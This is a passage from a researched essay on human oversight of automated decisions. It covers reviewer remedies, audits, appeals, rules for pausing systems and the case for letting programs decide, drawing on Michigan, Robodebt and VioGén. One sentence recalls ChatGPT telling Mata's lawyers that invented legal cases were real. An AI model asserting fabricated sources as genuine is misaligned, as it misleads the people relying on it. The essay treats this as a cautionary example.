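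The two figures are not strictly comparable. The count of 12 leaves out cases that a pathologist would have got wrong anyway, and the paper also promotes the model it tests. But the pathologists had expertise and could examine the tissue themselves, while Michigan's staff often had only an averaged wage as evidence.

### Remedies aimed at the reviewer

A reviewer who records her own decision before seeing the system's output gives the office an independent opinion, but evidence that this improves decisions is limited. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which some doctors used AI as a first opinion and others as a second. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. Recording the decision first also lets the office count later how often its staff abandoned a right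 answer for a wrong one.

In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing reviewers the program's confidence score made no significant difference on average. A score can help only if it is lower when the program is wrong. Mata's lawyers received an answer from ChatGPT that its invented cases were real, and a high score beside that answer would have misled them further.

Explanations have a more mixed record as a remedy. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its mistakes. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, deliberately biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Yet in the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI when its output came with explanations.

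These findings can both be true. Return to the program that is right in 90 of 100 cases, and suppose an explanation simply makes the reviewer more willing to agree with it:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs she accepts | 81 of 90 | 87 of 90 |
| Wrong outputs she reverses | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Correct final decisions | 87 | 90 |

Her average improves, but she now misses seven wrong outputs instead of four. If each of them is a false accusation of fraud, the average is the wrong measure.

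An explanation may be more useful to the person affected than to the reviewer, because she knows facts that the reviewer does not. If Michigan had told claimants that its computer had spread their wages evenly over 13 weeks, many could have replied with the dates they had worked.

An office can also measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some, as Skitka did in her experiment. If they catch 30 of 50 wrong outputs that a supervisor has mixed into their work, their true detection rate is probably between 46% and 74%. That estimate is precise enough to distinguish reviewers who check the outputs from those who approve nearly everything. The supervisor would have to use invented cases or withdraw the false results before they reached anyone. Reviewers who know about the test may look harder than usual, which would inflate the measured rate but benefit the people whose real files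 they review that day.

### Checks that do not depend on the reviewer

An outside auditor can find problems that an organisation has missed. The employers in the ICO's study apparently believed that their managers were making the decisions, until the regulator looked at what the managers did with low scores. In Rotterdam, reporters could measure what raised a person's score because the city gave them the model. But an audit can miss a fault if it checks the wrong thing. A statistician could have confirmed that Robodebt divided every annual income correctly, but it would have taken a lawyer to identify the legal problem.

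An expert working for the affected person has a stronger motive to find a fault. The Post Office's opponents made little progress in court until their expert could study Fujitsu's error records. In Houston, an economist had far more access than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores. The ruling in OQ's case entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the company that scores them. That information should help them ask better questions, but it may be much less than an expert needs to recalculate a score.

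Appeals correct mistakes only for people who appeal. Green points out that a right to human intervention relies on people to ask for help after a decision has already harmed them, and many lack the knowledge or money to do so. In Michigan, claimants had appealed about 7% of the 67,739 fraud findings that the state later counted, and when the agency reviewed the rest, it reversed 70% of them. A low appeal rate is therefore poor evidence that a system works. An appeal also does little for someone who must disprove a debt with payslips she no longer has.

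For the same reason, an agency that wants to know when to pause a system shouldn't rely on appeals alone. It could have independent staff re-examine 100 randomly chosen decisions a month and suspend the system if more than ten are wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, this rule would stop the system needlessly about once in seven years. If it were 20%, the first month's check would catch the problem more than 99% of the time. The staff would need better evidence than the original reviewers had, or they would approve the same mistakes.

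Pausing an automated system has drawbacks, especially if the program pays benefits as well as reclaiming them, but an agency can suspend demands for money and keep paying benefits. Australia kept issuing debts based on averaged income for more than two years after tribunal members began rejecting them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act would give the overseers of a high-risk AI system a "stop" button, but it doesn't set a rate of overturned decisions at which they must press it.

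### The case for letting the program decide

If a program is more accurate than the people who check it, a law that lets them make the final decision will cause mistakes. Reviewers in the hotel experiment lowered accuracy from 73% to 69%, and the bail studies suggest that some judges' overrides also make decisions less accurate. In a benefits agency or a hospital, the same drop would mean that the safeguard caused four more wrong decisions for every hundred people.

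Human review can also make decisions less consistent. Two officials may disagree on the same facts, while a program with fixed inputs gives the same answer each time. Green cites evidence that American judges often treated black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. Having a human make the decision doesn't help someone who loses her benefit because the official was tired or prejudiced. Britain's new rules allow an organisation to act on this argument by automating decisions and reviewing only those that people dispute.

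The argument holds only if someone has compared the program with people on the decisions it will actually make. Michigan would have struggled to show that its software was better than its staff at recognising fraud, and Australia could not have shown that averaging produced correct debts. The experiments also use tasks with known answers. Questions such as whether a claimant meant to deceive, or how much punishment an offender deserves, often have no known answer, so accuracy alone cannot settle who should decide them.

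A person and a program can also handle different parts of a task, rather than making the same decision one after the other. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work this way. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this result is exploratory, and their 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance. In a benefits agency, for example, software could calculate an overpayment from weekly wage records, and an official who had spoken to the claimant could decide whether she had lied.

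An agency could also let reviewers overrule the program in only one direction. Spanish police can raise a woman's VioGén rating if they think it is too low. Similarly, a benefits agency could let staff cancel a computer-generated fraud accusation but not add one. Some guilty people would escape a penalty, and overall accuracy might fall, but no reviewer could turn a correct clearance into a false accusation.
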